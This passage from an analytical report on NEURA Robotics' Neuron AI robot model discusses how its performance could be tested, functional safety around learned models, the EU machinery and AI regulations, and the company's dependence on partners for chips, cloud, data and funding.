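These are reasons not to enter somebody else's test, but they don't explain why NEURA publishes no results from its own. *FAVLA* and ForceVLA also lacked a suitable benchmark for touch, so they chose tasks for their own robots, counted the successes and compared their models with others. NEURA could do this with any job in the Munich hall.

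NEURA probably has much of the data already. According to Weights & Biases, Buchner's team tracks results in training, in simulation and on the real robots, and compiles reports that include both an overall figure and results for individual uses. So the company can presumably look up how often a robot completes a given task. Confidentiality may prevent it from publishing results for a customer's process, but that reason doesn't apply to tasks with washing machines.

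Investors may know more than the public does. Gadget Flow reported that NEURA has to meet internal performance targets to receive all of the money from its June funding round. Large investors evidently wanted something more measurable than a demonstration, though the targets could concern sales or deliveries instead of the robots' abilities.

NEURA could also protect its model while allowing outside tests. In *RoboChallenge*, developers never hand over their weights. NEURA could do the same with its own robots, letting outside testers give instructions and count results while the model stays on NEURA's computers. Even a poor score on a camera-only test would be useful if NEURA published it beside a better one with touch and sound, because the difference would support its central claim.

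### A test that NEURA could run

A convincing test would compare Neuron AI with a good existing model. GR00T is the obvious choice, since its weights are public and NEURA has used it before. Both models would control the same 4NE1 robot after fine-tuning on the same demonstrations of the laundry task. Nvidia or an outside laboratory should fine-tune GR00T, because NEURA has an incentive to tune its own model more carefully.

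GR00T's lack of touch and sound input wouldn't make the comparison unfair, because a customer wants to know whether Neuron AI works better than the alternative, whatever the cause. Testing whether the extra senses are responsible requires the separate experiment described earlier, with individual senses switched off.

The people who score the runs should not know which model is in control. This is fairly easy to arrange when both models use the same robot and the same clothes. Engineers load the models under code names, a computer picks the order at random, and the scorers watch from where they can't see the engineers' screens. Before the first run, everyone agrees on what counts as success, such as getting every piece into the dryer within 15 minutes without human help.

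The clothes should be new to both models, so the testers could borrow bags of laundry from volunteers and keep them sealed until training has finished. They should also use a washing machine that appears in none of the recordings, since *LIBERO-Plus* showed how much small changes to a scene can affect performance. In some runs they should leave the machine empty before the robot opens it, or take a shirt back out, so that the robot can't succeed by repeating a fixed sequence of movements.

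How many runs would this take? To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two success rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual statistical threshold, each model needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

attempts. For 80% and 90%, this gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.01, or 196. About 200 runs per model would therefore be enough.

The 200 runs have to be different. If the testers used 20 bags of laundry ten times each, a bag that was easy once would tend to be easy every time. With a moderate correlation of 0.2 between runs that use the same bag, the 200 runs would provide only as much information as 71 independent ones. Using 200 different bags would avoid this, and the testers could give both models the same bags so that neither gets an easier set.

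At 15 minutes per run, 400 runs take 100 hours, so ten robots working at once could finish in two working days. That is a small job for NEURA, which opened its Munich hall with about 100 robots. The university that shares the hall is NEURA's partner, so someone else should supervise the scoring, perhaps a customer or a testing institute.

NEURA should then publish every run, with video, the time taken and the cause of each failure, including falls and lost connections. If Neuron AI completed 180 of its 200 loads and GR00T completed 160, the advantage would be ten percentage points, with a margin of error of about seven points. That would be good evidence that Neuron AI is the better model for laundry, but a buyer who wants a robot to stack boxes would need a separate test.

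NEURA could get a smaller result in less than a week by having one 4NE1 handle 59 bags of strangers' laundry in a row, which would take about 15 hours. If none of the runs failed, the company could publish its first success rate for Neuron AI, which would be above 95% on a job that people understand.

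## What protects people when the model makes a mistake?

A robot could handle 59 bags of laundry without a failure and still injure someone on the sixtieth. Engineers therefore normally protect people with a simpler safety system, separate from the learned model, that can slow or stop the robot whatever the model commands. NEURA did not discuss safety in its launch announcement, so outsiders don't know how such a system would work with Neuron AI.

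### Why a learned model is hard to trust with safety

Until recently, the standards for industrial robots required all safety functions to meet a reliability level called "performance level d", according to IBF Solutions, which makes software for safety engineers. This level allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The 2025 standards largely replace this rule with a detailed list of safety functions, but the old level gives an idea of the reliability involved.

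Testing alone can hardly demonstrate it. If robots run for T hours without a dangerous failure, the highest failure rate that the test can't rule out, at 95% confidence, is about

λ_max = 3 / T

To get below one failure per million hours, T has to exceed three million hours. A hundred robots running day and night would need almost three and a half years to reach that total. If the developer retrained the model during that time, the count would have to start again.

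Engineers avoid this problem by building safety systems from simple parts. A relay or a brake fails in a few known ways, so engineers can calculate how often a dangerous fault will occur and duplicate parts to keep a single fault from disabling the protection. Nobody can list all the ways a network with billions of parameters might fail. In simulation, a modest change in camera angle or starting position made good models fail at most of their tasks.

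A learned model can still make a robot safer. It might recognise that a worker is about to reach into a crate before a simpler sensor detects the hand. Engineers can let the model slow the robot in such cases, as long as it can't raise the safety system's limits.

### A bad grasp beside a worker

Suppose a robot is packing bottles while a worker closes the crates at the same bench. The model mistakes the worker's gloved hand for a bottle and sends the gripper towards it.

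The first protection is already active, because a sensor has detected a person nearby and the safety controller has limited the arm's speed. How near is too near depends on how far the person and the robot can move before the robot stops:

distance = v_p (t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + v_r² / (2a)

Here v_p is the person's speed, v_r the robot's speed, t_r the system's reaction time, a the braking deceleration and t_s the braking time, which equals v_r / a. If a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the system reacts in 0.1 seconds and the arm brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, the arm needs a gap of 1.1 metres when moving at 1 metre per second and 0.36 metres when moving at 0.25 metres per second. These figures are illustrative, and a real design would add a margin for sensor error.

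The worker at the bench is closer than that, so contact is possible. A limit on the robot's working area doesn't help, because the worker's hand is where the bottles normally stand. The force limit still applies, so if the gripper presses too hard on the hand, the safety controller stops the arm without waiting for the model.

If the controller reacts to contact within 20 milliseconds, the slowed arm travels another 1.8 centimetres, which soft padding could absorb. At full speed it would travel 22 centimetres. A model with π0.7's timing could take more than 0.4 seconds just to respond, and even the slowed arm would move about 11 centimetres in that time.

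Stopping the arm isn't enough if the gripper has already closed on a person's hand. The gripper also needs a limit on its squeezing force and a way to let go. But a gripper that opens at every stop would drop glass bottles, so the designer has to decide which danger is worse for each task.

The emergency stop button is the last safeguard, because someone has to notice the problem and reach the button. Under EU law, manufacturers may use it only as a backup to other protection.

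If the model had instead gripped a real bottle badly and dropped it on the worker's foot, none of these layers would have prevented the injury. The person detector and the force limit respond to people and collisions, and neither detects a weak grip. A slip reflex in the hand might help, but a sturdy crate, plastic bottles or safety shoes would be easier to rely on.

### Why a humanoid can't simply switch off

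Cutting the power works well for an arm bolted to the floor, because its brakes close and hold it in place. A humanoid on two legs needs its motors to stay upright, so cutting their power can make it fall and create a larger hazard than the original one.

NEURA Robotics' *The humanoid robot 4NE-1* gives an earlier version's height as 180 centimetres and its weight as 80 kilograms. If a robot of that size toppled like a rigid pole, its head would reach the floor at

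v = √(3gL) = √(3 × 9.8 × 1.8) = 7.3 metres per second

or about 26 kilometres an hour, almost nine times the robot's listed top speed. A real robot bends as it falls, so its speed would differ, but 80 kilograms of metal and plastic landing on someone could cause serious injuries.

A humanoid therefore has to stop in stages. It can freeze its arms while its legs keep balancing, then kneel or sit, and only then cut the power. So the balancing software, leg motors, battery and tilt sensors are part of the protection, and they all have to keep working during the fault that caused the stop. This is hard to do, as in the Computex fall, when, according to Qualcomm, a communications fault set off a safe-falling mode.

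Keeping people out of reach of a falling robot would also protect them, but would prevent them from working beside it. A 4NE1 on a wide, stable wheeled base would avoid most of the risk of falling.

### What NEURA says about its sensors

Robotics 24/7 reported that NEURA set out to build robots that could work around people "without complex and costly safety systems". The company's product page for its humanoid, *Your Next Gen Humanoid Teammate*, advertises all-round perception and a sensor skin. The earlier 4NE-1 page lists a "touchless safe human detection sensor" and force-torque sensors that it says give the robot a sense of touch.

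The most specific description is of the third-generation 4NE1, whose artificial skin can sense a touch shortly before it happens, according to the German trade magazine Computer&Automation. NEURA can print the sensor onto curved surfaces as ink. The robot also has seven cameras, a laser scanner, microphones and a NEURA device called the Omnisensor. It is unclear whether the Gen 4, which has a textile skin, uses the same touch sensor.

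Such a skin could help the robot brake earlier by detecting a hand before touching it. But NEURA doesn't appear to have published a safety certificate for the humanoid's skin or person detector, or explained whether either works independently of Neuron AI. The very fast control that NEURA planned with Qualcomm doesn't resolve this, because a safety controller has to detect its own faults as well as react quickly.

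The same sensor signal can help a robot do its job or protect people, but the two uses require different engineering. Suppose a wire breaks in a fingertip and the reading drops to zero. A model using the sensor to grip a bottle may keep closing the fingers as if they hadn't touched the bottle yet. A protective device has to treat the lost signal as a fault and stop the robot.

Companies and institutes already make robot skins that protect people. Fraunhofer IFF's *Tactile Sensor Systems for Reliable Collision Detection* presents a pressure-sensitive cover that stops a robot when the contact force exceeds a limit, and whose soft surface works like a car's crumple zone. Touché Solutions had its T-Skin certified under ISO 13856-3, a standard for pressure-sensitive protective devices, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *T-Skin from Touché Solutions* (2020). NEURA could use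 one skin for both protection and touch sensing by sending its signal to the safety controller and a copy to Neuron AI. The model could then use the touch data but couldn't change the stopping threshold.

### The Machinery Regulation

On 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace the directive that now governs robots and other machines. Manufacturers must assess a machine's risks and meet safety requirements before selling it. Robots that NEURA places on the market under the old directive before that date can stay on sale.

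For most machines, the manufacturer can carry out the assessment itself. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that always need an outside assessment. Most are mechanical, such as lifts for servicing vehicles, but two cover safety systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", one for components sold separately and the other for systems built into a machine.

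Whether Neuron AI falls into these categories depends first on what it does. If it only moves the bottles, while conventional electronics detect people and limit force, the model performs no safety function and neither category applies. If NEURA used it to recognise people and decide when to slow down, a notified body (an officially approved testing organisation) would have to assess that system. The notified body would not have to assess the whole robot, according to guidance in the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026).

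Manufacturers can show compliance more easily for a conventional person detector. The Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the European Commission, notes that they can declare such products compliant themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards. The EU recognises these standards as a way to meet its legal requirements.

The meaning of "self-evolving" is less clear. A model like Neuron AI may learn only during training and keep its parameters fixed while the robot is working. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that such a model can still count as self-evolving if its behaviour comes from what it learned. The opposite reading is also plausible, since a fixed model no longer evolves. The Commission is preparing a guide, but its editors had not fully agreed on the text about AI-supported safety functions by October 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application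 of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

Even if Neuron AI has no safety function, the European Union also requires that the control system of a self-evolving, autonomous machine never make the machine act outside its "defined task and movement space". This requirement is awkward for a robot whose main attraction is learning new tasks. NEURA would presumably have to define the limits of each skill, including where the robot may move and what it may carry.

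### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

Machinery with high-risk AI originally had to comply with both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. In July 2026 the EU changed the rules to avoid overlaps, so most of the AI Act's duties no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

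The new requirements have to reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. They must also cover monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The French occupational-safety body EUROGIP points out in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that the practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

These rules will apply only to high-risk AI. AI inside a machine generally falls into that category if it is a safety component and the product needs an outside assessment. Under the amended AI Act, safety components include parts whose failure endangers people, even if their purpose isn't protection. A model that controls a heavy robot arm could qualify. But if the robot doesn't need an outside assessment, Neuron AI would probably still not count as high-risk. A company could avoid the strictest AI rules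 by keeping its model out of the safety system, which is also sensible engineering.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The AI Act amendments took effect |
| 7 September 2026 | The EU recognised the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 under the old machinery directive |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation starts to apply |
| Mid-2028 | Planned completion of the standard for balancing industrial robots |
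| 2 August 2028 | Deadline for the new AI requirements in machinery law to apply |

### Standards for arms and for balancing robots

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers its integration into a workplace. The EU recognized the standard in September, which gave manufacturers a clear way to meet the old directive. According to CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)*, the Commission planned to carry most existing standards over to the new Regulation.

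The standard suits NEURA's arms better than its humanoid. CEN's *EN ISO 10218-1:2025* (2025) excludes consumer products and robots in places open to the public, so a home laundry robot would need other standards. Even in a factory, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around, according to BSI, the British standards body. The standard for driverless trucks excludes machines that balance actively, and the one for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites.

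A new standard, ISO 25785-1, should fill this gap for industrial uses. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a company involved in the drafting. ISO still listed it as a committee draft in June 2026. The European version excludes hazards from severe conditions such as extreme climates and strong magnetic fields, according to DIN's German project page, *prEN ISO 25785-1*. E.ON would have to check whether this affects its plans for humanoids in substations.

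NEURA can sell a humanoid before the standard is ready. Until then, the company has to work out for itself how to meet the legal requirements on stability and stopping, and customers have no shared criteria for checking whether it has met them.

### When a new skill reaches the whole fleet

A new skill changes what a robot does after the manufacturer has declared it safe. Under the Machinery Regulation, a software change is a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires significant new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change must carry out a new assessment, according to the Regulation's preamble. The manufacturer's original risk assessment should already cover expected software updates.

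Suppose NEURA approved a robot for packing plastic bottles. A skill for packing slightly taller bottles would probably fall within the original assessment. But if a customer taught the robot to pack kitchen knives, the old force limit would no longer protect anyone. A push of 50 newtons spread over 5 square centimetres of padded gripper exerts 10 newtons per square centimetre, while the same push through a blade edge of 0.01 square centimetres exerts 5,000 newtons per square centimetre.

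If the robot then needed a new guard that required changes to its safety controller, and NEURA had not planned for this use, the customer would have to assess the modified robot. If a plastic sheath on each knife were enough, the change might not count as substantial, but the workplace would still need a new risk assessment.

Sending the skill to a thousand robots multiplies the risk because their workplaces differ. A movement that is harmless in one plant may pass close to a worker's head in another. NEURA could release each skill with fixed limits on how fast the robot moves, where it moves and which objects it handles, and block the skill from running until someone at the plant confirms that the limits fit. It could also send the skill to a few robots first and keep the previous version ready to restore.

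The safety software should stay outside these updates. Manufacturers must protect it against tampering, and the robot must be able to show which version it is running. The law also requires logs of safety software uploads to be kept for five years. If Neuron AI were part of an approved safety system, NEURA would probably have to return to the notified body after retraining it, which would be difficult for a team that retrains its models every day.

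## How independent is a robot model trained in Germany?

A company that wants to retrain a model whenever it needs to is better off owning the model than renting it. NEURA advertises Neuron AI as "AI built in Germany", which suggests independence but could refer to where NEURA trained the model, who owns the weights, who controls the data, who finances the company, or whose models, chips and software it relies on.

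A company can be German in one of these respects and foreign in another. KUKA, for example, develops industrial robots in Augsburg but belongs to the Chinese group Midea.

### Where NEURA trained the model

NEURA Robotics said in its launch announcement that it developed and trained Neuron AI in-house in Metzingen. This could mean that the team, the computers or both were there. Buchner, who leads the foundation-model team, told Weights & Biases that he works directly above one of the company's training halls, which is consistent with the team being in Metzingen.

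The computers could be there too. A common rule of thumb for training a transformer is

operations = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The recordings for π0 came to about 903 million time steps. With three pictures of 256 tokens each per step, one pass through them is about 0.69 trillion tokens. A model with 5 billion parameters, like π0.7, would need about 2.1 × 10²² operations. If a data-centre processor manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 64 of them would finish in a little over nine days.

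These numbers are illustrative, and real development takes many runs, some of which fail. But 64 processors fit in a single room, so NEURA wouldn't need a giant data centre to train a robot model of this size.

Amazon Web Services has agreed to provide the cloud for the Neuraverse, including training and data processing, and to connect the NEURA Gyms to SageMaker, its service for building and training models (Amazon, 2026). This doesn't contradict NEURA's statement, because NEURA may have trained Neuron AI on its own computers and use Amazon's for customers' skills. Amazon also has data centres around Frankfurt, so a model trained in its cloud could still be trained in Germany, though probably not in Metzingen.

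NEURA's statement covers only the model. According to The Robot Report's *NEURA Robotics to raise up to $1.4B in Series C funding* (2026), the company will expand manufacturing in Germany and India. NEURA moved development of the 4NE1 to Zurich in December 2025.

### Who owns the weights

NEURA probably owns Neuron AI's weights, since it calls the model its own and nobody has reported another owner. Ownership would let NEURA keep using the model, change it and decide who gets a copy.

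NEURA's work with Bosch could complicate Neuron AI's independence. The two companies plan to jointly develop "AI-based core and functional software", according to Evertiq's *Neura partners with Bosch to advance humanoid robotics* (2026). If some of that software became part of Neuron AI, Bosch might have rights to it. The companies haven't published how they divide such rights.

If a skill is a LoRA addition, the customer may own the small tables B and A, but they are useless without NEURA's base weights, W. A factory could therefore own its skill outright and still be unable to use it after a dispute with NEURA.

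### Does Neuron AI start from another company's model?

It is unknown how independent Neuron AI is. In January 2026, NVIDIA (2026) named NEURA among the companies using "GR00T-enabled workflows" to simulate, train and validate new robot behaviours. In October, NVIDIA linked Neuron AI only to its simulation programs, Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab. NEURA may have stopped using GR00T, or NVIDIA may have described only part of the work.

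In the Weights & Biases article, NEURA's "base model" means the model that customers fine-tune, so the term doesn't indicate what NEURA itself started from.

NEURA's claim that the model was "developed and trained in-house" is true in the strongest sense if the company started with random numbers and did all the training itself. The phrase would still fairly describe the robot model if NEURA started with an open vision-language model, as Physical Intelligence did with Google's Gemma, though much of the model's ability to interpret pictures and words would come from elsewhere. The phrase would be misleading if Neuron AI were a fine-tuned GR00T.

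Starting from open weights would hurt NEURA's marketing more than its independence. A supplier can't switch off a copy NEURA has already downloaded, although the licence may restrict how NEURA uses or sells the resulting model. NEURA would depend on the supplier mainly for better versions.

### Chips, software and the cloud

In January, Nvidia listed the third-generation 4NE1 among humanoids connected with Jetson Thor, its computer for robots. Two months later, NEURA agreed to work with Qualcomm on designs using Qualcomm's robot processors, including the Dragonwing IQ10 series (Robotics & Automation News, 2026). NEURA hasn't said whether Neuron AI runs on either company's chips.

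Having two chip suppliers gives NEURA some protection against a shortage or a price rise. But to switch, engineers have to convert the network for the new processor, often with less precise numbers to save memory, and then retest its speed and success rates. Both suppliers are American, so having two offers little protection against a change in US export policy.

The table lists NEURA's main partners and what losing each one would probably involve.

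| Company | What it provides or plans to provide | Named as an investor in June 2026 | If NEURA lost it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Simulation software, computers for robots | Yes | The trained model would still exist, but NEURA might need another simulator and other chips |
| Qualcomm | Processors for robots | Yes | NEURA would have to convert its software for another chip |
| Amazon | Cloud for the Neuraverse, training tools | Yes | NEURA would have to move data, training and fleet services |
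| Weights & Biases | Software for tracking training and tests | No | NEURA would need another tool and a copy of its records |
| Bosch | Factory data, joint software, possibly parts and final assembly | Yes | NEURA would lose access to new recordings from Bosch plants |
| Schaeffler | Factory data, actuators | Yes | NEURA would need other factories and other actuators |
| Tether | Software for running models locally, digital wallets for robots | Yes, as lead investor | Little would change for Neuron AI, since neither product is known to be part of it |

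Amazon would probably be the hardest to replace quickly, because a problem with the Neuraverse could affect many customers at once. Losing Nvidia's simulator would affect NEURA more slowly, because Isaac Lab is open source and NEURA could keep using the version it has.

Using foreign suppliers doesn't contradict the claim that NEURA developed the model in Metzingen. But its use of an American simulator and an American cloud weakens Reger's broader claim. When NEURA announced the Bosch partnership, he said the company wanted to create a European alternative to the big American and Chinese platforms, and spoke of "next-generation technologies developed independently".

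### Who finances NEURA

NEURA Robotics announced its latest funding round, of "up to" $1.4 billion, in June 2026. The round was led by Tether, which issues a digital currency pegged to the dollar and has its investment arm in El Salvador. Other investors included technology companies, Bosch, Schaeffler and the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender. The bank's vice-president, Nicola Beer, said the investment would strengthen Europe's "technological autonomy".

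NEURA may not have received most of the money yet. NDTV reported that a source told CNBC the full sum depends on performance milestones. NEURA did not disclose how much each investor had committed or already paid, according to cash.ch's *Deutsche Robotikfirma sammelt Milliardensumme ein*.

The round probably doesn't give any of its investors control of the company. The Next Web's *NEURA Robotics raises up to $1.4B in record robotics round* (2026) gives a valuation of about $7 billion. The investors together would receive 20% of the company (1.4/7) if that includes the new money, or about 17% (1.4/8.4) if it doesn't. Both figures assume all the money buys new shares, and some investors may have held shares already. A small shareholder can also negotiate a veto over decisions such as selling the company, and NEURA hasn't published the terms.

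The overlap between investors and suppliers seems more important than the size of their stakes. Tech Times' *Neura Robotics Raises Up to $1.4 Billion* (2026) points out that the investors closely match a humanoid maker's supply chain. Amazon called its investment an extension of the partnership and listed products it could contribute, including SageMaker and its own AI chips. Some of the money may come back to Amazon as cloud fees. Amazon is also considering NEURA's robots for its warehouses, which would make it a shareholder, supplier and customer.

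Such investors want NEURA to succeed, but they also benefit if it keeps buying from them. Leaving Amazon's cloud could be awkward for NEURA because Amazon is a shareholder and potential customer. There is no evidence that any investor has pressured NEURA to remain a customer.

Tether wants to add its own software, QVAC, which runs AI models on the device itself. NEURA will help test and deploy it, and Tether says it reduces dependence on large cloud providers (Tether, 2026). If NEURA used QVAC for Neuron AI, a robot could keep working through an outage at Amazon, though training the model would still need a data centre.

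### The Chinese beginnings

NEURA began as Han's Robot Germany, in effect a branch of the Chinese group Han's Laser, according to CzechCrunch's *Z Evropy firmu na roboty a AI nepostavíš, smáli se mu*. Reger had gone to China because he saw it as the fastest way to reach mass production. But Germans were still arguing about Midea's purchase of KUKA, and he soon concluded that close ties to Chinese money were a liability. He bought out his partners in 2020 and took on debt to bring production and development to Germany.

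That was six years before Neuron AI, and nothing in the reports connects Han's Laser with the model, so the company's origin doesn't contradict the German claim. The buyout may even have helped NEURA's sales prospects in the United States, where regulators in July 2026 banned imports of Chinese robots that didn't already have approval. NEURA also plans a Gym in Hangzhou, so future versions of the model may be trained partly on data recorded in China.

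### Who controls the data

The partnerships with Bosch and Schaeffler are the most German part of the project. Under the January agreement, workers in Bosch's plants wear sensor suits while Bosch and NEURA record their work, movements and surroundings. Schaeffler agreed in November 2025 to contribute production data to the Neuraverse and to introduce several thousand NEURA humanoids in its plants by 2035.

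The companies haven't disclosed who owns these recordings, whether NEURA may keep using them if a partnership ends, or whether the industrial partners can give the same data to another developer. For Bosch and Schaeffler, an obvious candidate would be Humanoid, a rival company in London in which both have also invested. In Germany, works councils also have a say, because an employer could use data from the suits to monitor its staff.

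According to Weights & Biases, other customers can fine-tune the model and either send the resulting data back to NEURA for the shared base model or keep the fine-tuned version and its data to themselves. They can also train a skill and sell it.

Sharing gives NEURA recordings of real work, including failures, that it can't easily reproduce in a hall. It can use them to train later versions of Neuron AI, which should then need fewer demonstrations for the next customer's task. The customer who shared gets a better model, but so do its competitors, so a bottling company that has spent months teaching a robot to handle an awkward bottle has good reason to keep the skill private. If most companies do the same, the shared model will improve more slowly at specialised jobs, where good data are hardest to find.

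A customer also can't easily take shared data back. Once NEURA has trained on a recording, deleting the file leaves its influence in the weights. To remove that influence reliably, NEURA would have to go back to a version of the model from before it used the recording and train again without it.

NEURA's marketing is less clear about privacy than its launch announcement is. *Neue Ära* (NEURA Robotics, 2025) promised that whatever one robot can do, all the others learn too. On its Neuraverse page, the company writes that "every deployment feeds insights back into the system". These insights may be only fault reports and usage statistics, but they could also include camera pictures. Customers who choose the private option should have the contract list exactly what data leaves the robot.

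Data kept private from other customers is still in Amazon's cloud. The CLOUD Act, a US law from 2018, lets American authorities demand data from American providers even when the servers are abroad. A customer can encrypt stored recordings and hold the key itself, but the computers normally have to decrypt them for training. For a company with sensitive processes, where the model is trained may therefore matter more than the developer's nationality.

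### Agile Robots takes the other route

Munich-based Agile Robots relies more openly on outside models. At GTC Berlin it presented the Agile ONE SN, a humanoid 1.4 metres tall that comes with Nvidia's GR00T preinstalled and a Jetson Thor built in. Nvidia says this package cuts the setup time for a research robot from weeks to days. Agile Robots also works with Google DeepMind, which gives it a second possible source of models.

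The Agile ONE SN is a research robot due in early 2027, so it doesn't show which software Agile Robots will use in factories. Buying a model lets Agile Robots switch if a better one appears, without discarding years of its own training. But competitors can use GR00T as well, so the company has to stand out through its hardware, data or service.

A purchased model also might not support all the robot's sensors. The Agile ONE SN has touch sensors in its hands, but the standard inputs of GR00T N1.7 are images, robot state and text. Someone would have to add touch to the model, much as ListenVLA added sound.

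### Should a robot maker own its model?

The financial case for owning depends on how many robots the company sells. If its own model costs F a year more to develop than a bought one, and a supplier charges p per robot per year, owning becomes cheaper above

number of robots = F / p

With F at $50 million and p at $1,000, the threshold is 50,000 robots. NEURA would pass it if it built millions of robots by 2030, as it plans, but might never reach it if sales stayed in the thousands. If an open model is free to license, p is zero and saved fees can never cover the cost of owning a model, so NEURA's own model would have to offer something the free one can't.

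Training its own model could let NEURA use touch and sound. The sensors it has built into its robots and data suits would be of little benefit if a supplier's model couldn't use their readings. NEURA can also decide when to change the model, so customers don't have to retest their robots' skills on a supplier's schedule. And it doesn't have to send customers' recordings to a model supplier that may also sell to its competitors.

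However, NEURA has to keep up with much richer companies. Nvidia argues that its open models let developers skip the expensive early training, and it went from GR00T N1 to N1.7 in less than two years. A company that buys a model also no longer has to depend on a distant server, because some models, such as the one Parada introduced for Google in 2025, run on the robot itself.

As a compromise, NEURA could take an open vision-language backbone and train everything related to touch, sound and movement in-house. It may already be doing this. Someone else would have paid for the training on images and text, and NEURA would keep control of the part it can't buy. But each time NEURA switched to a better backbone, it would have to repeat much of its robot training.
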